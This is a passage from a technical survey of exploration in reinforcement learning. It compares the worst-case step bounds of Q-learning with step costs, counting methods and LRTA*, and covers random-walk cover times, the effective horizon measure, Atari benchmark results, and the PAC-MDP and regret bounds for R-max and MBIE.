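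No entry can fall below the action's true value, which is never lower than −N. The table has at most N · k entries, so the agent reaches the goal within k · N² steps. Actions that leave the agent where it is can at most double this limit. If no two actions in a state lead to the same state, k is at most N, which gives Koenig and Simmons's bound of O(N³). For the lock with 20 correct moves, adding up the true values gives a limit of 651 steps. R-max takes at most 230 steps if one try per action is enough, and a random walk takes about two million on average.

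In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, Koenig (1997) tested the rule on a simulated robot that has to stack blocks on a platform. If the robot takes a block off the stack and puts it on the table, the whole stack falls. With 50 blocks, the Q-learner finished in 6,838 steps on average over 5,000 runs. A random walk would take about 3.4 × 10^15 steps.

### High starting values

The designer can also keep the reward at the goal and raise the starting values. Koenig and Simmons (1992) call this "initializing high" in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths*. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the agent discounts later rewards by γ per step, no action can be worth more than 1. Starting values of 1 are therefore optimistic, and the O(N³) bound holds again. In Koenig's proof, an entry of γ^m in the discounted table corresponds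 to −(m + 1) in the table with step costs, and the two agents make the same moves.

High starting values don't change the task, which is an advantage over a step penalty, which can. A step penalty is harmless when there is one goal and the agent should reach it quickly. But if one exit gives a reward of 10 and is 15 steps away, and another gives a reward of 1 and is 2 steps away, a penalty of 1 per step makes the nearer exit the better choice.

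To find its first goal, the agent needs an unsuccessful try to lower the corresponding table entry, but it doesn't strictly need optimism. Until a reward arrives, each update replaces an entry with γ times another entry. Multiplying the whole table by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the agent's choices, so a starting value of 0.01 produces the same moves as a starting value of 1. A starting value of zero is the exception, because it can't shrink.

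Optimistic starting values can help an agent keep exploring after it has found a reward. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong compared starting values on two chain tasks with noisy actions. The first task had a single reward at the end of the chain. Low but non-zero starting values did somewhat better than optimistic ones, and learning times for both grew at about the same rate as the chain got longer. An agent that started at zero did no better than random choice on the longer chains. The second task added another chain, so that the agent could easily reach a reward of 1 but still had difficulty reaching the reward of 10. Both agents with low starting values soon settled on the smaller reward and almost never left it, even though they took a random action 10% of the time. They did worse than purely random exploration, while the optimistic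 agent learned exponentially faster.

Noise brings a further problem, which Leslie Kaelbling called "sticking". An action may give poor results a few times by chance, its entry may fall below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. A small learning rate reduces the danger. Lim and DeJong prove that, with optimistic starting values, each update leaves the estimates no more than ε too low with probability at least 1 − δ if the learning rate is at most

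2ε²(1 − γ)² / (V_max² · ln(2/δ))

where V_max is the largest possible value. Take rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value. The learning rate then has to be about 0.00005. Their experiments used 0.05, so the good results there don't rest on the theorem, which in any case doesn't bound the learning time. Delayed Q-learning, a later algorithm that also works without a model, does have a polynomial bound, and Strehl, Li and Littman group it with E3 and R-max.

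Actions with uncertain outcomes are easier to handle if the agent assumes the worst, because it then doesn't need to average over outcomes. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) extends its analysis to Q-hat-learning, in which the agent values each action by its worst outcome. If each step carries a penalty and all values start at zero, Q-hat-learning also reaches a goal in O(N³) steps, provided that the goal remains reachable whatever outcomes occur.

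### What a map adds

In the worst case, an agent with a model and a planner doesn't do much better than one that only looks up the entries for its current state. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons consider every uninformed method, meaning any method that can't predict what an action does before trying it. These include E3, R-max and any other method that plans with a learned model.

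In their example, the agent starts in state 1 and the goal is state N. State i has one action that leads on to state i + 1 and one that leads back to each earlier state. Untried actions all look alike, so in the worst case the agent tries every backward action first. A trip back from state i to state j and forward again takes i − j + 1 steps. No plan can shorten it, because the only way forward is one state at a time. Adding up all these trips and the N − 1 final forward moves gives

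N³/6 − N/6

With 20 states, that is 1,330 steps. A random walk in the same space takes more than 19! steps on average, or about 10^17. Planning therefore can't improve the greedy Q-learner's worst case over all domains of this kind by more than a constant factor.

In particular domains it can. Koenig and Simmons describe an agent that tries new actions in the same order as the Q-learner but keeps a map, and uses it to take the shortest known route to the next untried action. By construction it never needs more steps than the Q-learner. In one domain, which includes a block of states that are all connected to one another, the Q-learner can need

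(N³ − 3N² − N + 3)/16

steps or more, while the agent with the map needs at most (3N² + 12N − 23)/8. With 101 states, those are 62,475 and 3,974 steps.

The Q-learner is slow here because a lower value in one state affects its neighbours only when the agent passes through them again. The agent can therefore spend a long time repeating actions in a region with nothing left to discover. With a map, it could work out that the region is fully explored without moving through it again.

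An agent with a map must still decide where to go. *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig, 1998) shows that heading for the nearest unvisited state does not minimise the worst-case travel time.

### Why counting can take exponential time

The simplest counter-based agent takes whichever action it has tried least often in its current state. Koenig's thesis calls this Edge Counting, and notes that Claude Shannon used it in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze. It is directed exploration by any definition, because the agent keeps a record for no other purpose. If the table stores each count as a negative number, the agent picks the highest entry, just as the Q-learner does, and only the update is different:

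- Edge Counting: Q(s, a) ← −1 + Q(s, a)
- Q-learning with a step cost: Q(s, a) ← −1 + max_b Q(s′, b)

This one difference is enough to make Edge Counting exponential. Koenig analyses a lock with two actions per state, except that the first state has only the forward one. If ties go against the agent, it needs

3 · 2^(N−2) − 2

steps to reach the goal. This is exactly the average for a random walk on the same lock. With 21 states it comes to 1,572,862 steps.

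In each state, the agent alternates between going back to the start and going forward. It therefore has to reach a state twice to get past it once, and each of those visits requires two visits to the previous state. Its counts are accurate, but it can only use them to compare actions within a single state. Nothing in state 5 shows that state 10 has an untried action, so half of the agent's choices in state 5 send it back to the start. This problem can matter even when ties don't go badly. In the block-stacking task, where the simulation broke ties at random, Edge Counting did almost as badly as the random walk.

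The calculation that bounded the Q-learner's steps doesn't work for counts, because a count can rise forever. The Q-learner can't lower an entry below the action's true value, so it runs out of entries to lower.

An agent using Node Counting looks one step ahead and moves to the neighbouring state it has visited least, so it has to know where each of its current actions leads. Koenig uses Node Counting as a model of "ant robots", simple machines that leave a trail on the ground and move to where the trail is faintest. They need no map, and they carry on even if someone moves them somewhere else.

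Node Counting can also take exponential time, as Koenig's thesis confirms with the block-stacking task. Every move in this task passes through an intermediate state in which the robot is holding a block. The number of visits to that state equals the number of times the robot has chosen the action leading to it, so Node Counting makes the same choices as Edge Counting.

The lock and the block-stacking task both have moves that the agent can't directly undo, but Node Counting can be slow even without them. Szymanski and Koenig (1999), in *The Complexity of Node Counting on Undirected Graphs*, prove that where every move is reversible, the number of steps can still grow at least as fast as

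N^√((1/6 − ε)N)

for any small positive ε. At N = 600 this is close to 600^10, or about 10^28, leaving constants aside. The slow cases include simple branching trees, according to Koenig, Szymanski and Liu (2001), in *Efficient and inefficient ant coverage methods*.

They contrast Node Counting with a second method that always covers the terrain in polynomial time and differs only in how the robot updates its marks. The standard method of this kind is Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), published by Richard Korf in 1990. Writing u(s) for the mark in state s, the two updates are:

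- Node Counting: u(s) ← 1 + u(s)
- LRTA*: u(s) ← 1 + the lowest mark among the neighbours of s

Both agents then move to the neighbour with the lowest mark. Under LRTA*, a mark never exceeds the true distance to the nearest unvisited state, so every mark stays below N while any state remains unvisited. If the agent enters a dead end, the LRTA* marks there soon show how far it is from an unvisited state, whereas Node Counting marks show only how often it has been there.

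Node Counting and LRTA* perform about equally on familiar test problems, so someone who tested only on puzzles and grids would conclude that the update rule doesn't matter. Koenig ran both methods 25,000 times on the eight puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame. Node Counting took 85,579 moves on average and LRTA* took 85,746. On an empty grid of 50 by 50 cells, Node Counting averaged 2,874 moves and LRTA* averaged 2,830. Neither difference was statistically significant. In *Open Problem*, Koenig asked whether Node Counting is always polynomial on grids, as experiments suggest.

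These are the worst cases for reaching a goal when actions are deterministic and the goal is always within reach:

| Method | What the agent stores | Steps in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Nothing | No limit; the average can be exponential |
| Edge Counting | A count for each action | At least exponential |
| Node Counting | A count for each state | At least exponential |
| Q-learning, cost per step, zero start | A value for each action | O(N³) |
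| LRTA*, one step of look-ahead | A value for each state | O(N²) |

LRTA* beats the Q-learner here because it can see where its current actions lead before it takes them.

### What Thrun's proof covers

Thrun proved that counter-based exploration takes polynomial time. This is consistent with the results on Edge Counting and Node Counting because Thrun's agent uses its counters differently. As Koenig describes the method, the agent keeps the counters in a second table beside its Q-values, and Thrun specified both how it chooses actions and how it updates its values to make the total time polynomial.

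Koenig's lock is deterministic, and its goal can be reached from every state. Picking the least-tried action therefore isn't always polynomial in environments of that kind. Thrun's guarantee applies to a particular rule for using the counters, not to every method that keeps counts.

Counts are enough if the agent can plan with them. If it records where each action led and always travels to the nearest action with a count of zero, then by the same reasoning as for E3 in a deterministic MDP, it will have tried every action it can reach after about k · N² steps. The counts hold the same information as in Edge Counting, but the agent now uses it in states far from where it was collected.

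### Exploring several steps ahead

ε-greedy explores one action at a time, whereas E3 explores by following a policy that may run for T steps. The Explore or Exploit Lemma depends on E3 doing this, because it guarantees a reasonable chance of escape only for some policy, not for a single action followed by a return to the usual behaviour.

The Q-learner with a step cost seems to be an exception only because it compares just the entries for its current state. Earlier updates have carried information from later states back to those entries, one state at a time, so the agent takes account of states several steps ahead without planning.

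Exploration with this longer view is usually called *deep exploration*. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of an agent that accepts losses over a series of actions and expects to learn something only several steps later. An exploration bonus can lead an agent to do this only if the agent includes the bonus in its planning, as in MBIE-EB.

Randomised value functions achieve the same effect with chance instead of a bonus. The agent uses its data to approximate a probability distribution over value functions, draws one function from it, and acts as if that function were correct. It can make the draw by adding random noise to the recorded rewards and fitting values to the altered data. Averaging over 100 observations of an action reduces the noise to a tenth of what it is with one, so the values of well-tested actions barely change between draws, while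 those of little-tested actions vary a lot. When a distant, little-tested action happens to get a high value, the fitting carries that value back from state to state, which makes the whole route to the action look attractive.

The agent also has to keep the same draw long enough to get there. Suppose an agent is ten moves from the edge of what it knows, and half of its draws favour going there. If it keeps one draw for the whole episode, it makes the trip in about half of its episodes. If it draws afresh at every step, and each draw independently favours the right move half the time, it gets there in one attempt out of 1,024. Those are the odds of a random walk, even though every draw takes the agent's uncertainty into account. This fits the earlier chain experiments, in which bootstrapped DQN could handle long chains when it kept one value estimate, but not when it drew a new one at every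 step.

### What the polynomial methods share

In all the polynomial methods, an action the agent has tried too little either looks at least as good as anything it has found so far or becomes the explicit target of a plan. Such actions also influence the agent's choices in states several steps away. In E3 and R-max, a planner spreads this influence, while in the Q-learner and LRTA* it moves back one state at a time as the agent travels. Edge Counting favours untried actions just as strongly, but only within the current state. A Q-learner whose values start at zero, with a reward only at the goal, can also pass information back, but it has no reward information to pass until it first reaches the goal.

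These methods also limit how long an action can stay attractive without leading to anything. In E3 and R-max the limit is a fixed number of tries, and in the Q-learner it is the action's true value. This limit makes the total time polynomial, because every unsuccessful trip brings an action closer to its limit.

The Q-learner has no separate memory for exploration, so such a memory is not one of the shared features. No one has shown that an agent needs all the shared features to be fast in a given environment. Even Edge Counting takes only polynomial time in some large classes of environments, including those in which every move is reversible.

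An agent with a polynomial guarantee can still be slow on small problems. On Lim and DeJong's first chain, with at most ten states, E3 took many orders of magnitude more steps to learn a good policy than a Q-learner that chose every action at random.

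## When undirected exploration is fast enough

Many agents that explore by chance learn perfectly well. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that successes from data-centre cooling to Atari video games relied heavily on ε-greedy and similarly simple rules. This is compatible with the exponential results, which depend on how particular environments connect their states and give out rewards. (Here ε is again the exploration rate of ε-greedy, not a target accuracy.)

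### Random walks that can go back

Suppose that actions are deterministic and that each action leading from a state s to a state s′ is paired with a separate action leading from s′ back to s. An action that leaves the agent in the same state counts as its own partner. Every state then has k actions leading into it and k leading out, so a long random walk visits all N states equally often. On average, the agent takes each action in each state once every N·k steps.

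This limits how long the agent needs to see everything. When it has just moved from s to s′, it will make the same move again after N·k steps on average, and it has to return to s first. The trip from s′ to s and back therefore takes at most N·k steps on average. If the states are all connected, N − 1 of these links are enough to join them, and a tour that follows each link once in each direction visits every state. The expected time to visit them all, called the cover time, is therefore at most

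k · N · (N − 1)

Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues (1979) proved in *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems* that, on any connected graph whose edges can be walked in both directions, the cover time grows at most as the number of edges times the number of nodes N, and so never faster than N³.

In a corridor of 21 states, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back, the formula gives at most 840 steps to visit every state, and going from one end to the other takes 420 steps on average. The combination lock of the same length differs only in that a wrong move returns the agent to the start, and it takes 2,097,150 steps on average.

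The agent doesn't have to see where it is. According to Karloff, Paturi and Simon (1988), Aleliunas and colleagues also showed that a single random list of moves, with length on the order of k²N³ log N, very probably visits every node of every connected two-way graph with N nodes and k edges at each node.

Resets break the pairing of actions. In the lock, the agent can enter the starting state directly from every other state, but each later state has only one way in, from the state before it. With two actions, each state gets half as many visits as the one before. If both actions in the last of 21 states lead back to the start, the agent spends about one step in two million in that last state. Being able to undo every move isn't enough to prevent this. In Whitehead's random walk, the agent can always go back, but when P+ is above one half, a single inward action reverses several outward ones.

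### Covering length

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, ask when an agent can act at random for a fixed number of steps, switch to exploiting, and still learn in polynomial time. They build on the covering length L, the number of steps after which the agent has tried every action in every state with probability at least 1/2, from any starting state. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved that Q-learning takes time polynomial in L, though the exponent is about 4.3 even with the best learning rates.

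Liu and Brunskill bound L with two properties of the random walk. One is φ(s), the share of its time that the walk spends in state s in the long run. The other, λ, is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix called the walk's Laplacian. It is small when the environment has a bottleneck, such as a narrow door between two large rooms. Their bound is

L ≤ 8k · ln(4Nk) · (2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1) · Σ_s 1/φ(s)

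where φ_min is the share of the least visited state. Random exploration therefore takes polynomial time if 1/φ_min and 1/λ are both polynomial. In the corridor, φ(s) is 1/21 everywhere and λ is 1 − cos(π/21), or about 0.011, which gives a bound of 48 million steps. Since the walk visits every state within 840 steps on average, the theorem is better at sorting environments into polynomial and exponential ones than at predicting a running time.

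φ_min is large enough when an environment has what Liu and Brunskill call locally symmetric actions. This is the pairing described above, extended to noisy actions by requiring both actions in a pair to work with the same probability. Most grid worlds satisfy this condition. Liu and Brunskill also argue that the Atari game Pong nearly does, which would help explain why ε-greedy agents learn it easily. Their argument treats the angle at which the ball arrives as the entire state, ignores the ball's speed, and assumes the opponent always answers a given angle in the same way. This model differs greatly from the real game, so the explanation is at most plausible.

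Restarts needn't be harmful if they put the agent in varied places. Liu and Brunskill give Pong and the racing game Enduro as examples and contrast them with Montezuma's Revenge, where death sends the player back to the start.

They also prove polynomial bounds for two kinds of environment that the main theorem can miss. In the first, all actions in a state lead to nearly the same distribution of next states, so a random agent ends up in much the same places as a skilled one. For instance, a robot arm may have many ways to pick up a cup that earn different rewards but all end with the cup in its hand. In the second, the random walk has a reasonable chance of jumping from any state to any other in one step.

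### The myopic exploration gap

Covering length takes no account of rewards, and an agent that gets useful rewards along the way may not need to visit everything. The myopic exploration gap, which Dann and colleagues use to bound the number of episodes ε-greedy needs, does include them. Let π be the policy that the agent currently thinks best, and π′ any alternative. In the tabular case the gap is

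α = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of (V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

where V is a policy's expected total reward per episode. The number c must be large enough that neither π nor π′ takes any action, in any state at any step, more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. An alternative therefore counts for a lot if it earns much more than π and the agent often stumbles on it while exploring around π. The alternative doesn't have to be optimal, because any improvement is enough to move the agent on.

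Dann and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a grid in which the agent can just reach the goal in 13 steps if it makes no detours. In the first, only the goal gives a reward. In the second, there are also small rewards along the shortest path. In the third, the small rewards lead into a corner away from the goal.

Suppose there are four actions, ε is 0.1 and the breadcrumbs are three steps apart. The agent takes any particular action other than its favourite with probability 0.1/4, or 1 in 40. If π is wrong at all 13 steps, the agent completes the right path with probability 1 in 40^13, so c has to be 40^13. With breadcrumbs along the path, it only has to get three moves right to reach the next improvement, and c falls to 40³. Putting these numbers into the formulas in the paper gives the following values of 1/α², the main factor in the bound on episodes:

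| Rewards | 1/α² |
|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at most 4.3 × 10^7 |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal | at most 4.3 × 10^7 until the agent follows the trail, then 2.7 × 10^21 |

The full bound multiplies these figures by further factors, so their ratios are more informative than their absolute values. Dann and colleagues also construct MDPs in which ε-greedy needs on the order of N/α² episodes, so the dependence on α isn't just a product of their proof.

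If actions don't affect the next state, 1/α² is at most k/ε divided by the square of the reward the agent is missing, however long the episode is. In the example, k/ε is 40. Recommending articles to a stream of unrelated visitors is roughly this kind of problem.

### The effective horizon

Neither of these measures was designed to predict how well real deep learning agents do. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that would predict this, starting from a very simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At the first step of an episode, GORP tries each action m times, playing at random afterwards until the episode ends, and settles on the action with the highest average total reward. It then repeats the procedure for the second step, and so on to the end. If comparing single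 actions isn't enough, it compares all sequences of d actions, again with random play afterwards.

With episodes of T steps, this takes T² · k^d · m steps in total. The effective horizon H is defined so that the total equals T² · k^H, which means that

H = d + log_k m

for the best choice of d, where m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. H replaces the full horizon T in the exponent, so a low H means that random play gives good guidance about what to do next.

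If a lock requires 20 correct moves in a 20-step episode, one mistake rules out the reward, and H is about 20, no shorter than the episode. If the lock instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct move until the first mistake, H falls to about 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is still about 5 if the same total reward comes at the end of the episode. Delay alone therefore doesn't defeat random exploration, and the original lock is hard because a partly correct attempt earns no reward.

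Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of generated games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They built full tables of states and transitions, some with tens of millions of states, because the bounds they wanted to compare can't be calculated without them. For the covering length and the effective horizon, they used upper limits calculated from the tables instead of exact values. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, including some they shortened to keep the tables manageable. They then trained two standard agents, both of which explore by chance, for five million steps in each environment. DQN does Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO is a policy-gradient method. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 environments and PPO in 95, while neither found one in 36.

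In 104 of the 155 environments, the action with the highest value under purely random play was also the best action for an expert. PPO solved 77% of these environments (80 of 104) but only 29% of the others (15 of 51).

The next table shows how well four bounds predicted the agents' learning times. The correlations compare predicted and actual rankings of difficulty. The accuracy columns show how often a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether the agent would succeed at all.

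| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, k^T | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10^10 times | 63% | 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times | 72% | 85% |
| Directed exploration, N · k · T | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times | 86% | 86% |

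The effective horizon is clearly the best measure for ranking environments, and does about as well as using one agent's learning time to predict the other's. Its lead in accuracy is less impressive, since always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, and the covering length is almost as accurate as the effective horizon for DQN. The comparison omits the myopic exploration gap because Laidlaw and colleagues found that the bounds based on it were impractical and often vacuous.

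For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. With three actions, the formula gives about 180 million steps, far below the worst-case bound of about 10^25. Both agents needed fewer than 1.5 million.

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use when actions have random effects. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues therefore developed SQIRL, which also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict the results. They tested it on the same 155 environments, with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, which inflates its total, but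 the close match between the environments it solved and those PPO and DQN solved is good evidence that all three agents depend on the same property.

### Bonuses against ε-greedy on Atari

If random exploration is good enough in many environments, an exploration bonus should bring little benefit there. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested this on Atari games in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier comparisons had often changed the learning algorithm along with the bonus, but this study used the same agent throughout (Rainbow, an advanced relative of DQN) and changed only the bonus. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement, even on the seven games that an earlier paper had identified as hard to explore. On easier games the bonuses could lower scores, sometimes below ε-greedy's.

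Directed exploration did better in an earlier experiment. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) gave DQN a bonus for reaching states that a learned model predicted badly. On 14 Atari games, the agents with bonuses learned much faster than the ε-greedy agent and often kept improving after it had levelled off. In one game, the agent learned to resurface in time because the model predicted the result of resurfacing badly, which earned the agent a bonus. The bonus was less useful when a game suddenly looked very different, because the model then predicted almost everything badly and nearly every state got the same bonus.

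The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 2015 experiment used a weaker agent and games on which earlier methods had done particularly poorly, which left more room for improvement. Together they suggest that a bonus can help on selected games, but that part of the gain may disappear with a better underlying agent. Neither result provides much evidence about tabular directed exploration, because a neural network's prediction error is a much less reliable record than a visit count.

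### Repeating a random action

Dabney and colleagues think the main fault of ε-greedy is that its exploration doesn't persist from one step to the next. They illustrate this with an open grid where the agent's preferred policy goes straight down from the top. Even if half of its steps are exploratory, the agent hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path.

Their remedy is for the agent to pick a random duration along with each random exploratory action, and repeat the action for that long. Suppose there are four actions, ε is 0.1, and the agent's policy would choose down at every step. From a given state, ordinary ε-greedy goes left for ten steps in a row with probability 1 in 40^10, or about 1 in 10^16. If every duration from 1 to 20 steps is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 73. Dabney and colleagues report that many ways of drawing the duration improved exploration across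 a large set of environments, and that ones modelled on how animals forage did especially well.

The rule is still undirected, because the agent keeps no record of where it has been. It works well when useful behaviour often consists of doing the same thing for a while, as in walking across a room. It works especially well in a lock where the same action is right in every state, because a single long repetition opens the lock. If the right action changes from state to state, long repetitions don't help and the agent does worse than a random walk.

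ε-greedy has advantages that this version keeps. It is simple, and the agent's exploration doesn't depend on how learning is going, so a bad estimate can't lead to bad exploration that makes the estimate worse still. Simply raising ε doesn't provide persistence, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports an attempt to fix poor exploration in a DQN-style agent by raising ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5. The learning curves were barely distinguishable, and the researchers turned to shifting the rewards by a constant instead. If the shift is downwards, it makes untried actions look attractive in the same way as Koenig and Simmons's cost per step.

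### Selected benchmarks and shaped rewards

All this evidence comes from benchmarks, which aren't a random sample of the tasks people might want an agent to do. Researchers tend to keep using an environment if existing agents make some progress on it, and those agents mostly explore at random. Commercial video games also give out points often, to keep human players interested. The finding that random play pointed to the best action in 104 environments may therefore reflect how people choose and design environments more than what environments are like in general.

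Researchers also sometimes test exploration methods on games that are unusually hard. Dabney and colleagues suspect that much recent work on exploration overfits to a handful of hard games, and the 2015 experiment used games selected for their difficulty. Which method does better on average depends on the mix of games, so a benchmark average can't show which is better in general. This objection applies less to the relationship that Laidlaw and colleagues found within their benchmark. They predicted failures as well as successes, and a different mix of environments would change the number of each more than it would change the relationship.

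Designers can also make a task easier by adding rewards, as with the helpful breadcrumbs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' 77 versions of MiniGrid with added rewards, the effective horizon predicted the change in learning time moderately well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Yet Dann and colleagues prove that one popular scheme, potential-based reward shaping, does not change the myopic exploration gap in a tabular MDP, because the added rewards cancel out over an episode and every policy earns the same total as before. They attribute the scheme's practical success to an effect similar to setting high or low starting values. GORP also compares totals, so rewards that cancel exactly shouldn't affect it either. The changes in the MiniGrid experiment presumably come from rewards that didn't fully cancel.

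The newer comparisons fit the same pattern. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) compares uniformly random exploration with a DQN rewarded for exploring. In a grid world with a short horizon, random exploration did slightly better. In a chain that required seven correct choices between two actions, random exploration would need 2^7 = 128 episodes on average to reach the informative state once. That is still practical, but each further choice doubles the number of episodes.

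### What to check before choosing

The theoretical measures are hard to use in advance. Computing the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, and anyone who has that table can plan without exploring. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) raises a similar problem with guarantees that depend on how fast the agent's walk mixes and how often it visits each state, because both are unknown at the start and can be arbitrarily bad. But a practitioner can learn a good deal from the rules of the task and a short trial with a random agent.

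Resets are the easiest feature of a task to check. If failure sends the agent back to one fixed starting point and success requires a long run of right choices, the task resembles the combination lock. If a simulator allows it, starting episodes from varied states removes much of the problem.

Dead ends take more thought to assess. The practitioner can ask whether the agent can undo a typical action, and whether a random action is more likely to lose progress than to make it. Some dead ends make random exploration unacceptable even if it would be fast. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone, which can't crash thousands of times in the real world, and a medical system, which can't try dangerous treatments at random.

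Whether reward is dense enough depends on how many unusual choices in a row the agent has to make before its total reward improves. If that number is B, ε-greedy needs about (k/ε)^B attempts. With k = 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 1,600 attempts for B = 2, 64,000 for B = 3 and about 100 million for B = 5. Having more actions increases the number of attempts. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two agents for controlling electricity grids that had so many possible actions that their designers replaced plain ε-greedy. These agents simulate the most promising actions and take the one with the best immediate reward, which trains them faster but can miss actions that bring more reward later. It also matters whether the small rewards lead towards the large one.

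Running a random agent directly measures the number of steps to the first reward. If the agent finds the reward in one episode out of 500, a learning agent will soon have rewards to learn from. If it finds nothing in 10,000 episodes, the chance per episode is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could be 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 10^12. Repeating the trial on shorter versions of the task helps to distinguish these cases. Random exploration may well be fast enough on the full task if the time to the first reward roughly quadruples when the task doubles in length, as in the corridor, but it will be too slow if that time doubles with every added step, as in the lock.

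## How far the polynomial bounds have been lowered

R-max's guarantee is polynomial, but it requires an enormous number of tries. Take an environment the size of the 20-move combination lock, with N = 21, and let T = 20, the maximum reward 1 and ε = 0.1. K1 is the number of tries after which R-max trusts its estimates for an action, and the main term of Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for it is

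(4 · 21 · 20 · 1/0.1)³ = 16,800³ ≈ 4.7 × 10^12

A random walk opens the lock in about 2.1 million steps on average, so it would open the lock more than two million times before R-max had tried a single action the required K1 times. That calculation uses ε = 0.1, which is loose enough that an agent that never opens the lock already counts as near-optimal, because the lock gives a reward of 1 at most about once in 20 steps, an average of 0.05. At ε = 0.01, K1 is a thousand times larger.

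The proof needs 4.7 × 10^12 tries because it covers every MDP of this size, including very noisy ones. On the lock itself, one try per action is enough, so the large bound does not mean that R-max is slower than random choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that K1 is the only one of their bounds that matters when implementing the algorithm, and in practice programmers set it far lower. With two actions, T = N − 1 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed total number of tries grows roughly as N^7. The random walk's 2^N passes it at N = 58, when both are close to 3 × 10^17.

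### PAC-MDP and regret

Kakade defined the sample complexity of exploration as the number of steps at which the agent's current policy, starting from its current state, is worth at least ε less than the best policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in N, k, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). It is *efficient* PAC-MDP if its memory and computing time per step are also polynomial.

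The definition doesn't restrict when the bad steps happen. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) explains that it can't, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there. The definition also doesn't require the agent to know when it has found a good policy.

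Over M episodes, an agent's regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy, is

(V* − V_1) + (V* − V_2) + ... + (V* − V_M)

where V* is the best policy's expected reward in an episode and V_m is that of the policy the agent used in episode m.

An agent that always falls short by ε/2 makes no mistakes by the PAC-MDP measure, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, M. To make regret grow more slowly than M, the agent has to get ever closer to the optimum. However, regret that grows as √M allows serious mistakes to continue forever, as long as they become rarer. A regret bound still shows how long it takes to find a good policy. If the regret after M episodes is R, a policy drawn at random from those the agent has used falls short by R/M on average.

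### The main bounds side by side

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) considers every MDP that is reasonably consistent with the agent's data and plans in the most favourable one. MBIE-EB, a simpler version, adds a bonus of β/√n instead. Delayed Q-learning needs no model. Mormax is a variant of R-max introduced in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010).

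The remaining methods have regret bounds. UCRL2, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) traces to Jaksch and colleagues, uses an idea like MBIE's to maximise average reward over one unbroken run. Its bound depends on the environment's diameter, D. UCBVI, which Azar and colleagues published in 2017, learns in episodes and adds bonuses to a learned model. Jin and colleagues added bonuses to Q-learning in 2018. Their regret bound is larger than UCBVI's by a factor of √T, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026).

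In the table, rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is a loss of reward per step, and t is the number of steps so far. T is the mixing time in the first row. In the other rows, it is the length of an episode, or 1/(1 − γ) for an agent that discounts. The last column uses N = 21, k = 2, T = 20 and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms. For regret bounds, it gives the number of steps until the average loss per step falls to ε.

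| Method | What the bound limits | Leading term | Example, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-max, original analysis (2002) | Exploratory steps | k · (NT/ε)^4 | 6.2 × 10^14 |
| R-max, later analyses (2003, 2009) | Steps spent acting badly | N² · k · T³/ε³ | 7.1 × 10^9 |
| MBIE and MBIE-EB (2008) | Steps spent acting badly | N² · k · T³/ε³ | 7.1 × 10^9 |
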